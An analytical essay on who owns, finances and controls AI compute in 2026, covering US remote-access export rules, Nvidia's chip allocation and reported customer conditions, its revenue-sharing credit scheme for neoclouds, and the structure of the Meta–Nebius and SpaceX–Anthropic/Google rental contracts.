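The US government has legal authority over Nvidia but still needed rules for resale and rental, and it began to close both gaps in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a licence requirement now covers advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion.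 The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that customers could otherwise use data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping.

Chips can be counted even when many parties own them, because few firms supply them. Controlling their use requires further conditions on each owner, and enforcing those conditions takes more work as the number of owners grows. Barnett would shift some of that work to the hardware by making new chips function only if they can prove their location. This could help against smuggling, but it would not reveal who is renting a chip. It would also give whoever runs the location system power over every owner, which would be unwelcome to a country that bought chips to become less dependent.

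### What spreading ownership achieves

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that concentration poses the greatest risk to human rights when four conditions coincide: a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque, and users have no effective way to have those decisions reviewed. The provider's terms then work much like private law, so the human-rights case against concentration depends on more than company size.

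Spreading ownership helps mainly with the second condition. A user refused by one provider can try another, but fifty small providers can all be opaque and offer no appeal. The number of providers alone also doesn't show that users can switch. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes judging competition by several indices, including ease of switching and access to strategic inputs, alongside market power.

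Regulators can also act on large owners without breaking them up. Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua argue in Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022) that compute suits competition remedies better than data or talent, because it is physical and easy to count. An authority could order a company to sell a data centre, or to rent capacity to competitors on equal terms. Bologa quotes Gail Slater, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, who worries that a dominant cloud provider will give its own AI products better access to compute. An equal-terms rule would directly address that worry.

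The weak point of such rules is enforcement. Vipra and Myers West are most concerned that compute increases its holders' political power as well as their profits, and a company with enough political power can weaken the regulator. Leaving ownership concentrated and relying on good access rules therefore requires trust in the regulator. Anyone without that trust has a stronger reason to spread ownership, but also a reason to worry about Barnett's plan, which gives governments more control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the sensible view that neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can contest the decisions that affect them.

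Spreading compute more widely has a clearer benefit for research. Marciniak points out that universities without large-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their most advanced models. Cloud credits from those companies help, but they can steer research towards topics that suit the provider. No university could afford to match a frontier developer's compute, but testing a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. The developer must still let outsiders have the model, and owning chips doesn't guarantee that.

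How much spreading compute improves resilience depends on the threat. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Spreading compute across more sites in more places reduces the harm from such attacks, even if one company owns all the sites. Having more owners helps if one goes bankrupt or changes its policy. Neither helps much against a flaw in Nvidia's software, because most sites would be running it.

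Wide ownership may also not last. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. A public programme that helps small owners buy chips should therefore decide at the start who may buy the chips if an owner fails.

### What few owners achieve

Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that most data-centre costs rise roughly in line with computing capacity, so large owners save less on construction through economies of scale than one might expect. Computing equipment makes up 70–80% of the upfront cost, so a hyperscaler that gets a 5–10% discount on all of it cuts its total upfront cost by 4–8%. These figures are for data centres of 100 megawatts or more, and a university with 200 chips would probably face a larger cost disadvantage.

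Small owners lose more through idle time. If six laboratories each need 200 chips for two months a year and each buys its own cluster, every cluster would sit idle for the other ten months. The laboratories could instead take turns on one cluster at a sixth of the cost, though they would need rules for sharing it. A shared cluster also needs only one team of skilled staff, who are scarce.

New methods can train a model across distant sites with less communication between them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt that this will help small owners catch up: the methods do not reduce the total compute required, and the hyperscalers can adopt them too.

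Security and inspection provide a stronger case for concentration. The roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would fill 2,000 sites of 10,000 each, or 20,000 sites of 1,000. Every extra site needs guards, secure networks and occasional visits from inspectors. This favors having fewer sites, but each site can hold chips that belong to many owners.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, explicitly separates owning chips from controlling their use. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work, such as running existing models, but would have to house them in monitored facilities. Existing data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalent chips could be converted into such facilities, while clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move to a manageable number of secure sites.

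A group of universities could adopt the same arrangement voluntarily by placing their chips in one data centre. The hardware would be as easy to find as under Barnett's proposal to offer small buyers cloud access, but a hyperscaler would not own it. The company running the building could still cut the power, so the universities would need a contract that limits when it may do so. The building would also be a more valuable target. Using fewer sites makes inspection easier but reduces resilience, regardless of who owns the chips.

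### To whom, for what work and at what scale

Policymakers first have to decide who should receive the chips. Another US hyperscaler would give renters more choice but would not give a foreign government more control. A single national cloud company would give that government more control but renters little more choice. If the aim is to limit the power of the largest firms, the new owners, unlike CoreWeave, must not depend on those firms as customers. Recipients must also be able to track their chips, or wider ownership will make diversion easier.

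The kind of work matters just as much, since training a frontier model takes far more chips than running or testing one. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible markets, depending on whether entering the AI market remains expensive and whether models become interchangeable. If entry costs fall and models are interchangeable, users can switch easily and it matters less who owns the largest clusters. If each generation of models needs more capital than the last, the largest companies keep their lead. Nobody choosing chips today knows which market they will face, so capacity for testing and running models is a safer purchase than capacity for training, because it would be useful in all four.

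The minimum scale depends on the work, and for frontier training it is high and rising. The European Union plans up to five "Gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each, but construction had not begun by June 2026, when OpenAI's site in Abilene already had about that many. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) concludes that Europe and other middle powers could probably train frontier models in the next few years if they pooled their compute, but would need much more investment to keep up. If world capacity continues to grow 3.3-fold a year, a cluster that has 1% of it today and does not expand will have 0.3% in a year and 0.09% in two.

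A country that mainly wants protection against being cut off can aim for less compute. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that states need only enough pooled compute to make their dependence reversible. A country can work out this amount by listing the services that must not stop, estimating the chips they need, and checking that it can keep those chips running for as long as a change of provider would take. If the budget does not cover the minimum for the chosen work, a shared cluster or rented time is a better purchase than dividing the money among more owners, which would leave all of them short.

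## Obtaining chips from suppliers that choose their buyers

A government or university that can pay for the chips it needs may still not find anyone willing to sell or rent them. When chips are scarce, Nvidia decides which buyers receive them, how many and when. This practice, called supplier allocation, also affects buyers who never deal with Nvidia, because their server maker or cloud company depends on Nvidia for its own chips.

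### Five routes to a working chip

| Route | Smallest practical order | Wait | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct purchase | Probably thousands of chips | Depends on order date and site readiness | Demand forecast, purchase order, a data centre on schedule |
| Server maker | One eight-chip server | Months, or up to a year in a shortage | Prices that move with memory costs, sellers' own limits on rental |
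| Long cloud contract | Often thousands of chips | None if the site is running, otherwise until it opens | About five years of take-or-pay, or one year with heavy prepayment |
| Another chip family | One chip if rented, a very large order if bought | Depends on the same memory and packaging plants | Adapting software, a supplier that may also be a competitor |
| Pooled purchasing | A shared cluster of roughly 500 to 1,000 chips | The wait for chips plus the time to agree on terms | Equity in a start-up, or rules for sharing time |

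The minimums are rough estimates based on announced deals. In July 2026, for example, Nvidia named two cloud companies buying with its support. Sharon AI is deploying up to 40,000 chips, and Firmus plans a campus for up to 170,000. A university that wants 200 chips would almost certainly have to get them elsewhere.

An organization buying AI chips would probably go to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro. At about $30,000 a chip, the processors in one eight-chip server cost around $240,000. The wait can change quickly. In 2023, buyers of H100 servers commonly waited 36 to 52 weeks, according to TechPowerUp (2024), but by February 2024 the wait was down to three or four months and some companies were reselling chips they no longer needed. Prices have also become harder to predict. Liu reports in *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable* that shortages of memory and other components have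 raised Nvidia server prices so quickly that cloud companies struggle to set budgets.

A long cloud contract avoids buying chips but commits the customer, usually for five years. Such contracts are take-or-pay, so the customer pays for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, an analysis from SemiAnalysis by Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), reports that a few neoclouds still offered one-year rentals in mid-2026, but some wanted up to the full contract value in advance. Start-ups often had to accept fewer chips than they needed or a start date far in the future.

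Even the largest companies use this route. Rallies' *Google Signs $920M Monthly Deal for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs* reports that Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. That comes to about $30 billion, or roughly $11.50 per chip per hour. Nishball and colleagues put the going rate for a six-year fixed contract on Nvidia's GB300 at about $4.00 an hour. Contract length can hardly explain a gap this large. Google may have paid extra for capacity that SpaceX had already built.

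A buyer can avoid waiting in Nvidia's queue by using another company's chips. Anyone can rent a single TPU from Google or Trainium chip from Amazon, but so far only very large customers have been able to buy them outright, such as Anthropic, which ordered $21 billion of TPUs. The buyer has to adapt its software, and its new supplier may compete with it. *Nvidia and the Hyperscalers High Stakes Poker Game*, from the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha (2026), describes Nvidia as trying to turn its three biggest customers' product into a commodity while they try to do the same to Nvidia's. A buyer can use that rivalry to bargain, but switching suppliers won't avoid the shortage of memory and packaging, which affects both sides.

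Pooling is the least developed of the five options. The closest examples are clusters that venture capital firms have bought or planned for the start-ups they invest in. SemiAnalysis describes such investors renting out clusters of 512 or about 1,000 GPUs for short periods at well below neocloud prices, in exchange for equity. Universities could pool money in the same way without the equity, but before ordering they would have to agree on who gets access first, and they could lose their place in the queue during that delay.

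### Why a seller would ration instead of raising the price

Nvidia says it serves customers in the order they come, rather than raising prices until demand matches supply, the textbook response to a shortage. Jensen Huang described this policy in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, as reported by Liang in *Nvidia says GPU allocation follows first-come, first-served principle, not highest bidder*. According to a fuller text of that story on SemiWiki, Nvidia looks at a customer's forecasts and purchase orders, checks whether the data centre is ready, and then allocates by order date. Customers whose data centres are unfinished may drop down the list. Nvidia does not raise a quoted price when demand grows.

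Nvidia, with 86% of the market, could charge more during a shortage, but it has reasons not to. Its customers plan years ahead, and a cloud company that expects to pay double during a shortage will invest less in Nvidia's products or start designing its own chips. An auction would also favour the richest bidders, the hyperscalers, some of which design rival chips. Selling to smaller companies at the ordinary price keeps more customers without their own chips in the market.

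Suppliers have a reason to check that a buyer is ready to install its chips. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a neocloud could rent out a GB300 for $6.75 an hour in its first year. If the chip sits idle for six months because the building isn't ready, the neocloud loses nearly $30,000 in rent, and another customer could have used the chip in that time.

Rationing has costs of its own, however. A buyer that needs $n$ chips and expects to receive only a fraction $p$ of its order has a reason to order

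$$\frac{n}{p}$$

chips. If it expects half, it orders 2,000 to get 1,000. When many buyers do this, the seller cannot tell real demand from padding, and a sudden improvement in supply leaves buyers with chips they never wanted. Fortune (2024) described another pressure: customers treat the contest as zero-sum, since every chip they receive is one a rival does not. "We allocate fairly," Huang said in February 2024, as quoted by Robison (2024), in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*. Outsiders cannot check that claim without seeing the orders. It matters commercially all the same, because a buyer that suspects favouritism will pad its orders further or go to AMD.

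### What Nvidia reportedly required in November 2026

Nvidia reportedly added three conditions in November 2026 and has published none of them. The technology news site The Information reported two, which Faisal (2026) relays in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. According to that report, neoclouds must give Nvidia a list of their customers and the capacity each one needs before they receive any chips, and Nvidia can take chips back if the data centre meant for them falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment.

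The customer list probably helps Nvidia detect padded orders. If two neoclouds are pursuing the same start-up, each may count the start-up's 5,000 chips as demand, and Nvidia can spot the duplicate only by comparing their lists. But the list also shows Nvidia who will use the chips, which most governments don't know. A neocloud has reason to worry about sharing it, because Nvidia has invested in other neoclouds that might want those customers.

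The right to take chips back could mean moving an order down the queue before delivery or recovering the chips afterward. Once the chips are delivered, the buyer normally owns them, so Nvidia would need a clause in the contract to recover them. Before signing, a buyer should find out which meaning applies, what counts as late, and whether a delay caused by the power company counts against the buyer.

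The third condition limits cloud companies' business with Chinese firms. The *Financial Times* reported on November 3 that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) adds that the newspaper relied on five people familiar with the matter, that the rule covers only new contracts, and that Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes one reaction among foreign cloud providers: "It will definitely hurt business".

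The rule is hard to follow precisely because it is unwritten and accounts differ on what the 51% measures. Stan refers to services, Udinmwen to revenue, and Faisal to GPU capacity. Suppose a neocloud rents 550 chips to Chinese firms at $6 an hour and 450 to other customers at $8. It would pass a revenue test, because the other customers bring in 52% of its revenue, but fail a capacity test, because Chinese firms use 55% of its chips.

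Some of Nvidia's sellers have gone further than Nvidia. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that these sellers told neoclouds they would supply no chips if any capacity went to Chinese firms. The warnings followed the new US rule on remote access to chips. A seller that cannot easily check a neocloud's tenants can stay safe by simply ruling out all Chinese ones. A server maker could therefore refuse to sell to a neocloud that meets Nvidia's own limit.

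Reuters reported at the end of the month that Nvidia will also require neoclouds outside the United States to verify the location of their chips, a plan relayed in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia has given no start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai, but perhaps not Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

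Nvidia's leadership changed twice while these reports came out. According to *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Huang resigned in November and returned as chief executive on November 23, less than two weeks later. Colette Kress, the finance chief, ran the company in between. The board had opened an inquiry after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang, and the inquiry continues. The board had ruled out his return six days before reinstating him. It changed its mind after meetings with Huang and input from "senior levels" of the US government (The New Indian Express, *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after US government input*, 2026).

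The change in leadership mattered to buyers. Huang has always closely watched how Nvidia divides chips among its cloud customers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, so a buyer's place in the queue may depend partly on who runs the company.

### The AI Compute Partnership

Nvidia's most ambitious attempt to choose its buyers, which became known as the AI Compute Partnership, began with a blog post on July 1, 2026. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Pairs Revenue Sharing With Credit Support to Finance AI Cloud Buildouts* notes that Kress co-wrote the post. The programme addressed the difficulty some neoclouds had in borrowing to buy chips. Lenders would finance the chips if a hyperscaler had signed a five-year contract to use them, but were reluctant to do so if the neocloud planned to rent them to many start-ups for a few months at a time. Small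 developers therefore had too few places to rent chips.

Under the programme, Nvidia makes a take-or-pay commitment of its own. For about six years it stands ready to rent the neocloud's capacity at prices agreed in advance, which guarantees the neocloud a minimum income even if customers stay away. Lenders can then rely on Nvidia's credit rating. They typically check that income at the guaranteed prices would be at least 1.3 times the loan payments. In return, Nvidia takes a share of any rent above the guaranteed price, on top of what it earned by selling the chips.

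Nishball and colleagues work through an example with a 40% share. In the first year the guaranteed price is $3.68 an hour and the neocloud rents its chips out for $6.75, which is $3.07 more. Nvidia receives $1.23 of that difference, and the neocloud keeps the other $1.84 along with the $3.68, or $5.52 in all. If $P$ is the average rent over the six years, the example's average guarantee of $2.36 and Nvidia's average take of 18% of the rent imply

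$$0.4\,(P - 2.36) = 0.18\,P$$

so $P$ is about $4.29 and Nvidia receives about 77 cents an hour. For a chip that is never idle, this adds up to roughly $40,000 over six years, close to the price of a GB200. Huang's statement that quoted prices do not rise with demand can be true and still leave out a good deal. Under the partnership, Nvidia's total income from a chip rises and falls with the rental market.

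The guarantee is designed to be unattractive to use. A neocloud that fell back on it would roughly break even or lose a little, while in the same model it earns 25.4% a year on one-year rentals to customers. Without the guarantee it would earn 40.7%, if it could find a lender. SemiAnalysis sells market data and advice to GPU lenders, so it has an interest in this kind of lending growing, but that does not affect the arithmetic.

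Nvidia presents the programme as a way to open up compute to start-ups, researchers and regional companies. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers*, points to a commercial motive as well, Nvidia's wish to depend less on hyperscale customers. The two aims fit together well, at least while the hyperscalers are building rival chips.

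Accounts differ on who could rent the supported capacity. In early July, Nishball and colleagues wrote that a neocloud was free to rent to any customer for any length of time, though they thought a six-year contract with a single customer would go against the spirit of the programme. 凤凰网's *规避反垄断审查，消息称英伟达暂停与多家AI公司的收益分成协议* (2026) relays a late-August *Wall Street Journal* report that Nvidia told some cloud companies that they could rent only to customers it had approved, and that it preferred many small AI start-ups to one large customer. The terms may have changed over the summer, or they may have differed between partners, since each negotiated separately.

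The newspaper also reported that Nvidia had paused some of the deals the week before. Some employees had told current and potential customers that the programme might attract antitrust scrutiny, and some partners disliked Nvidia's attempts to influence how they ran their businesses. Nvidia denied the pause on August 28. Its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the business model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand" (*Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*). Both accounts could be accurate, because Nvidia could have kept the programme while pausing some deals. By then, Nvidia had committed about $36 billion.

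On August 17, Nvidia (2026) announced that it would provide credit support for PORTS-Pike, a data centre campus in Ohio where OpenAI will be the customer for all 8 gigawatts of computing capacity and Nvidia the exclusive supplier of computing infrastructure. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) puts the guarantee at $105 billion. Nvidia's preference for small start-ups evidently applies to only some of its deals. In Ohio, it gained a commitment to its equipment from a developer that might otherwise have bought elsewhere.

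The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* reports that Nvidia had more than $170 billion at stake in neoclouds by October, and likens the company to a central bank for chip buyers. Faisal reports that Nvidia's November disclosures included up to $32 billion in possible purchases of neocloud capacity. Those purchases take effect only if the neocloud finds financing, installs the equipment and wins Nvidia's approval. The figures probably count different things, so the drop from $36 billion to $32 billion is not good evidence that the programme shrank.

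### Who reviews the supplier's choices

The partnership could give chip access to developers that lenders and hyperscalers had ignored. If it works, a start-up with money but no credit rating could rent a large cluster for six months, which was hard to do before. Governments have tried for years to widen access through public programmes, but few of these are as large as a single 40,000-chip deal.

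But the supplier decides who benefits. It can favour small start-ups this year and a single large customer the next, and a company it turns down may never learn why. All four of Marciniak's conditions for a risk to human rights seem to be met, even when the supplier chooses well. A developer that Nvidia rejected might have other ways to get chips, but if most neoclouds rely on Nvidia for both chips and credit, Nvidia's approval would affect nearly all of those alternatives.

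Competition law offers one form of review. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported in August that the financing schemes could expose Nvidia to a lawsuit. When a supplier limits whom its buyers may resell to, US courts usually weigh the harm to competition against the benefits in each case, an approach the Supreme Court adopted in *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977). Tenant approval is hard to judge this way because spreading chips among many start-ups may well help competition between AI developers, while tying their landlords to Nvidia hurts competition between chip designers. A court would also take years to decide, and a start-up that missed its allocation could be out of business by then.

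The US government reviews some of the suppliers' choices of buyers through export controls, but it checks for prohibited users rather than fairness. Nvidia's board answers to shareholders. Neither would ordinarily hear a complaint from a hospital or university whose order was delayed by six months.

A lighter review could work faster. Nvidia could publish its criteria and give refused buyers written reasons, and a competition authority could inspect a sample of allocations in confidence. An inspector would mainly need the order dates, readiness checks and delivery records to check whether Nvidia filled orders "first come, first served". Nvidia would object because its order book is commercially sensitive, but regulators handle comparable material whenever they review a merger.

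A government placing a large order can already ask Nvidia for a delivery date, a fixed definition of delay, limits on what Nvidia may do with the users' names, and a term that gives Nvidia no right to approve users later. How much of this the government gets will depend on how much Nvidia wants the sale.

### The market in late November 2026

Nvidia may have become more eager for sales. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in the weeks before its report. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to offload servers they had rented.

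Thousands of B300s, one of Nvidia's newest chips, reportedly came up for resale after companies had bought them for data centres with Chinese tenants. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) cites the dealer GPU Mart, which attributes the surge to the US rule on remote access. Asian data centres also began looking for American tenants, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026).

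The price figures suggest a problem with one chip rather than a general glut. Faisal reports that B300 rents fell about 7% in a month, to $7.19 an hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that they fell to $10.85 in the last week of November, while rents rose for the older B200, to $9.52, and for the H100 and H200. The two B300 figures are so far apart that they must measure different kinds of rental, so only the direction is comparable. A general collapse in demand for AI computing would probably have lowered rents for the older chips too. This conclusion calls for caution, though, because a rule about Chinese customers does not obviously explain why start-ups are giving up servers.

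Rents had been rising before this. Nvidia reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The slack of early 2024, when buyers were already reselling H100s, had not lasted either. A buyer that delays its order because chips are plentiful this month risks having to buy when they are scarce again.

A real glut would weaken Nvidia's threat to withhold chips, because the threat works only on buyers that cannot get them elsewhere. With thousands of B300s on the resale market, a neocloud can buy some without showing anyone its customer list, and one dealer in Shenzhen openly said that his customers include Russians and Iranians. Nvidia would keep more control over its newest generation, which only it and its partners can supply for a while.

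Nvidia's power as a guarantor could even grow as rents fall, because lenders would worry more about whether neoclouds can repay them and so value Nvidia's promise more. That promise would also become more expensive to keep. In the example from Nishball and colleagues, the guaranteed price in the first year was $3.68. If B300 rents kept falling 7% a month from $7.19, they would reach that price in about nine months, and neoclouds would start to call on the guarantee. Kress told investors on November 17 that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in its support, which suggests that fewer neoclouds will get it.

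The timing suggests that Nvidia wants its buyers' customer lists mainly to show the US government that it knows where its chips are going. If so, buyers will keep handing over their lists even when chips are plentiful, because the export rules do not depend on scarcity. If Nvidia instead wants the lists mainly to divide up scarce chips, it should lose interest in them once supply catches up.

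## Choosing who owns, finances and runs the chips

An organisation that has found a seller must still decide whether to buy the chips or rent them. Buying means owning the chips, taking on debt and running a data centre. Renting avoids all three but leaves another company able to end the organisation's work. In many large arrangements, one company owns the chips, another lends the money and a third runs the machines. Each gains certain powers if one of the others stops paying.

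### Six structures

| Structure | Holds title | Carries the debt | Controls access | Takes over after a default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User owns and runs the chips | User | User | User | User's lenders, if the chips secure the loan |
| Hyperscaler rents them out | Usually the hyperscaler | Hyperscaler, on its general credit | Hyperscaler, within the contract | Whoever buys the business from its creditors |
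| Neocloud rents them out | Neocloud or its subsidiary | The same company, with chips and customer contracts as security | Neocloud, within its lenders' and supplier's conditions | Lenders, who can sell the chips or bring in another operator |
| Special-purpose vehicle leases them out | The vehicle | The vehicle | The company that leases the chips | The vehicle's lenders |
| State owns them | State or public agency | Taxpayers | Operator, under the programme's rules | A new operator that the state appoints |
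| Several institutions own them jointly | Members, or a company they share | Members, as their agreement divides it | A committee, or fixed quotas | Other members, if they may buy the share |

A lender that finances chips normally takes a security interest in them, which is a right to seize and sell them if the borrower defaults. A neocloud usually pledges its customer contracts too, because a five-year contract with Microsoft can be worth more than used chips. Hyperscalers can borrow on the strength of their whole business, so their lenders rarely have a claim on a particular server. Amazon's customers therefore face little risk that a creditor will seize the chips they use, and a greater risk that Amazon will decide to use those chips for something else.

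A special-purpose vehicle is a company created to hold one set of assets and the debt that paid for them. If it fails, its lenders can normally claim only what it owns. In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital formed one for the buildings of a data centre in Louisiana, with the funds owning 80% and Meta 20%. Meta leases the site for an initial four years and can extend the lease. It keeps part of an owner's risk because it promised the vehicle a capped payment if it leaves and the site has lost too much value.

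The wording of a joint loan determines how much each owner may have to repay. If six universities each guarantee the whole debt and one runs out of money, the lender can demand all of it from the richest. If each guarantees only a sixth, the lender will probably charge more interest. State ownership avoids most of these problems, since a government seldom defaults on a computing centre. But the contractor that runs the machines may fail, and the state then needs passwords, documentation and trained staff to keep them working.

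### Meta's contract with Nebius, layer by layer

*Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) recommends asking which layer each company in a data-centre story owns. The question is useful for deals such as the March 2026 contract between Meta and Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam. Nebius (2026) announced that it would provide Meta with $12 billion of dedicated capacity over five years, starting in early 2027.

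Data centres mostly buy electricity from the local grid, according to International Energy Agency figures that Global Data Center Hub cites. The utility's customer is Nebius or its landlord, so Meta would have no contract of its own with the utility, the company best placed to shut everything down.

**Building.** Nebius will spread the capacity over several locations, so the buildings may have different owners. It owns a data centre in Mäntsälä, Finland, and has rented space elsewhere, including in Kansas City. Where Nebius rents, Meta's service also depends on Nebius paying its rent.

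The property firm JLL expects a data centre's structure and basic systems to cost an average of $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, or about $1.1 billion for 100 megawatts, before any computers are installed. Tenants typically pay for the computers. JLL forecasts $1.2 trillion of new data-centre property between 2026 and 2030 and another $1–2 trillion of tenants' equipment, so equipment would make up 45–63% of the total. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the share at 70–80% for large AI sites. JLL's figure is probably lower because its forecast covers data centres of all kinds, and ordinary servers cost less than AI chips.

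The building can also become outdated. Nvidia is moving to 800-volt direct current from 2027 for racks that draw around a megawatt each, and an older building will need new electrical and cooling equipment before it can house these racks. The lease should specify who pays for the upgrade.

Nebius will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, the generation after Blackwell. Meta is buying computing capacity, so Nebius presumably keeps ownership of the chips and can rent them to someone else when the five-year contract ends. Nebius has to pay for the chips long before it receives the full $12 billion from Meta. In September 2025, it told investors that it planned to borrow against an earlier contract with Microsoft. If it does the same here, its lenders will have a claim on Meta's payments and possibly on the chips.

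Nvidia also has a financial interest in the outcome. It announced a $2 billion investment in Nebius five days before Meta's deal with the company, according to The Next Web's *Meta commits up to $27 billion to Nebius* (2026).

Nebius operates the machines and Meta uses them. Meta also committed to buy up to $15 billion of additional "available" capacity in certain future Nebius clusters, which brings the maximum to $27 billion. "Available" probably means capacity that other customers have not taken. If so, Meta's commitment works roughly like Nvidia's take-or-pay commitments to other neoclouds, and lenders can count on a buyer for those clusters before Nebius has found other customers.

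Meta already owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Renting additional compute from Nebius gives it more capacity without having to borrow money or find sites. If Nebius defaulted, Meta would have to negotiate with Nebius's lenders over chips it did not own. Its strongest bargaining position would be that the lenders would badly want its payments to continue.

### SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google

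SpaceX trains the Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It also rents chips to both companies. Anthropic's contract is reportedly worth nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026), and Google's is reportedly worth $30 billion (Moon, *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month*, 2026).

SpaceX's filings confirm the monthly payments behind those totals. Anthropic's fee is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, reduced in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online, according to a passage from SpaceX's May prospectus reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Google's $920 million a month appears in a supplement that SpaceX filed on June 5, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors.

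Anthropic's payments have since grown. Anthropic's October prospectus (S-1) put them at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December, and at up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. SpaceX has not published the monthly figure. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that SpaceX has not named Anthropic in any filing since June. SpaceX's third-quarter report attributes 34.5% of its $14.6 billion revenue, or about $1.68 billion a month, to an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg reported is Anthropic. Payments would be expected to fall between $1.25 billion and $3.1 billion a month while deliveries were under way, so the $3.1 billion is credible, although it rests on Anthropic's filing alone.

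The two tenants pay very different prices per chip. SpaceX's final prospectus in June gave about 325,000 GPUs for Anthropic, and a month has about 730 hours:

$$\frac{1{,}250{,}000{,}000}{325{,}000 \times 730} \approx \$5.27$$

Anthropic pays less than half of Google's rate of about $11.50 per GPU-hour. Newer chips could account for much of the difference. Colossus 1, which makes up most of Anthropic's original share, has many older chips, and its roughly 220,000 GPUs amount to only about 280,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). If all the other GPUs in both deals are Blackwell chips at 2.5 H100e each, Anthropic pays about $3.16 per H100e-hour and Google pays $4.58, which is still 45% more. Google signed a month after Anthropic, when SpaceX knew it had a tenant willing to pay the lower price.

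### What protects a tenant from a rival landlord

The contracts protect Anthropic's and Google's access to the chips for a few months at a time. Either side can end Google's agreement on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026. Neither side can cancel Anthropic's two agreements before January and March 2027 respectively, and after that the notice period is also 90 days. SpaceX could therefore have all of these chips back by the middle of 2027. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short contract term.

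Anthropic, as the tenant, can also leave early. If it gave notice as soon as it could, it would probably owe less than $20 billion from December 2026 onwards. The headline total of $120.5 billion assumes that neither side leaves.

Ninety days is a short time to replace this much capacity. If Customer B is Anthropic, SpaceX received about $5 billion from it in the third quarter, roughly half of what Anthropic reportedly spent on compute and infrastructure. Anthropic spent years building software that moves work between Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The software makes moving easier, but another data centre must have chips to spare. The separate dates in Anthropic's two agreements help a little, since SpaceX could not give notice on everything at once before March.

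SpaceX's reliance on the rent is probably a better safeguard than the contract. Its AI business brought in $7.6 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the rentals alone at more than half of SpaceX's revenue. That is too high for the third quarter, when the whole AI business, including Grok and the coding tool Cursor, made up 52%. But it may soon be right, because the two tenants will supply about 56% if they pay in full and SpaceX's other revenue stays flat. Musk warned in November that renting out chips might pay better than developing new AI, and told engineers they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs.

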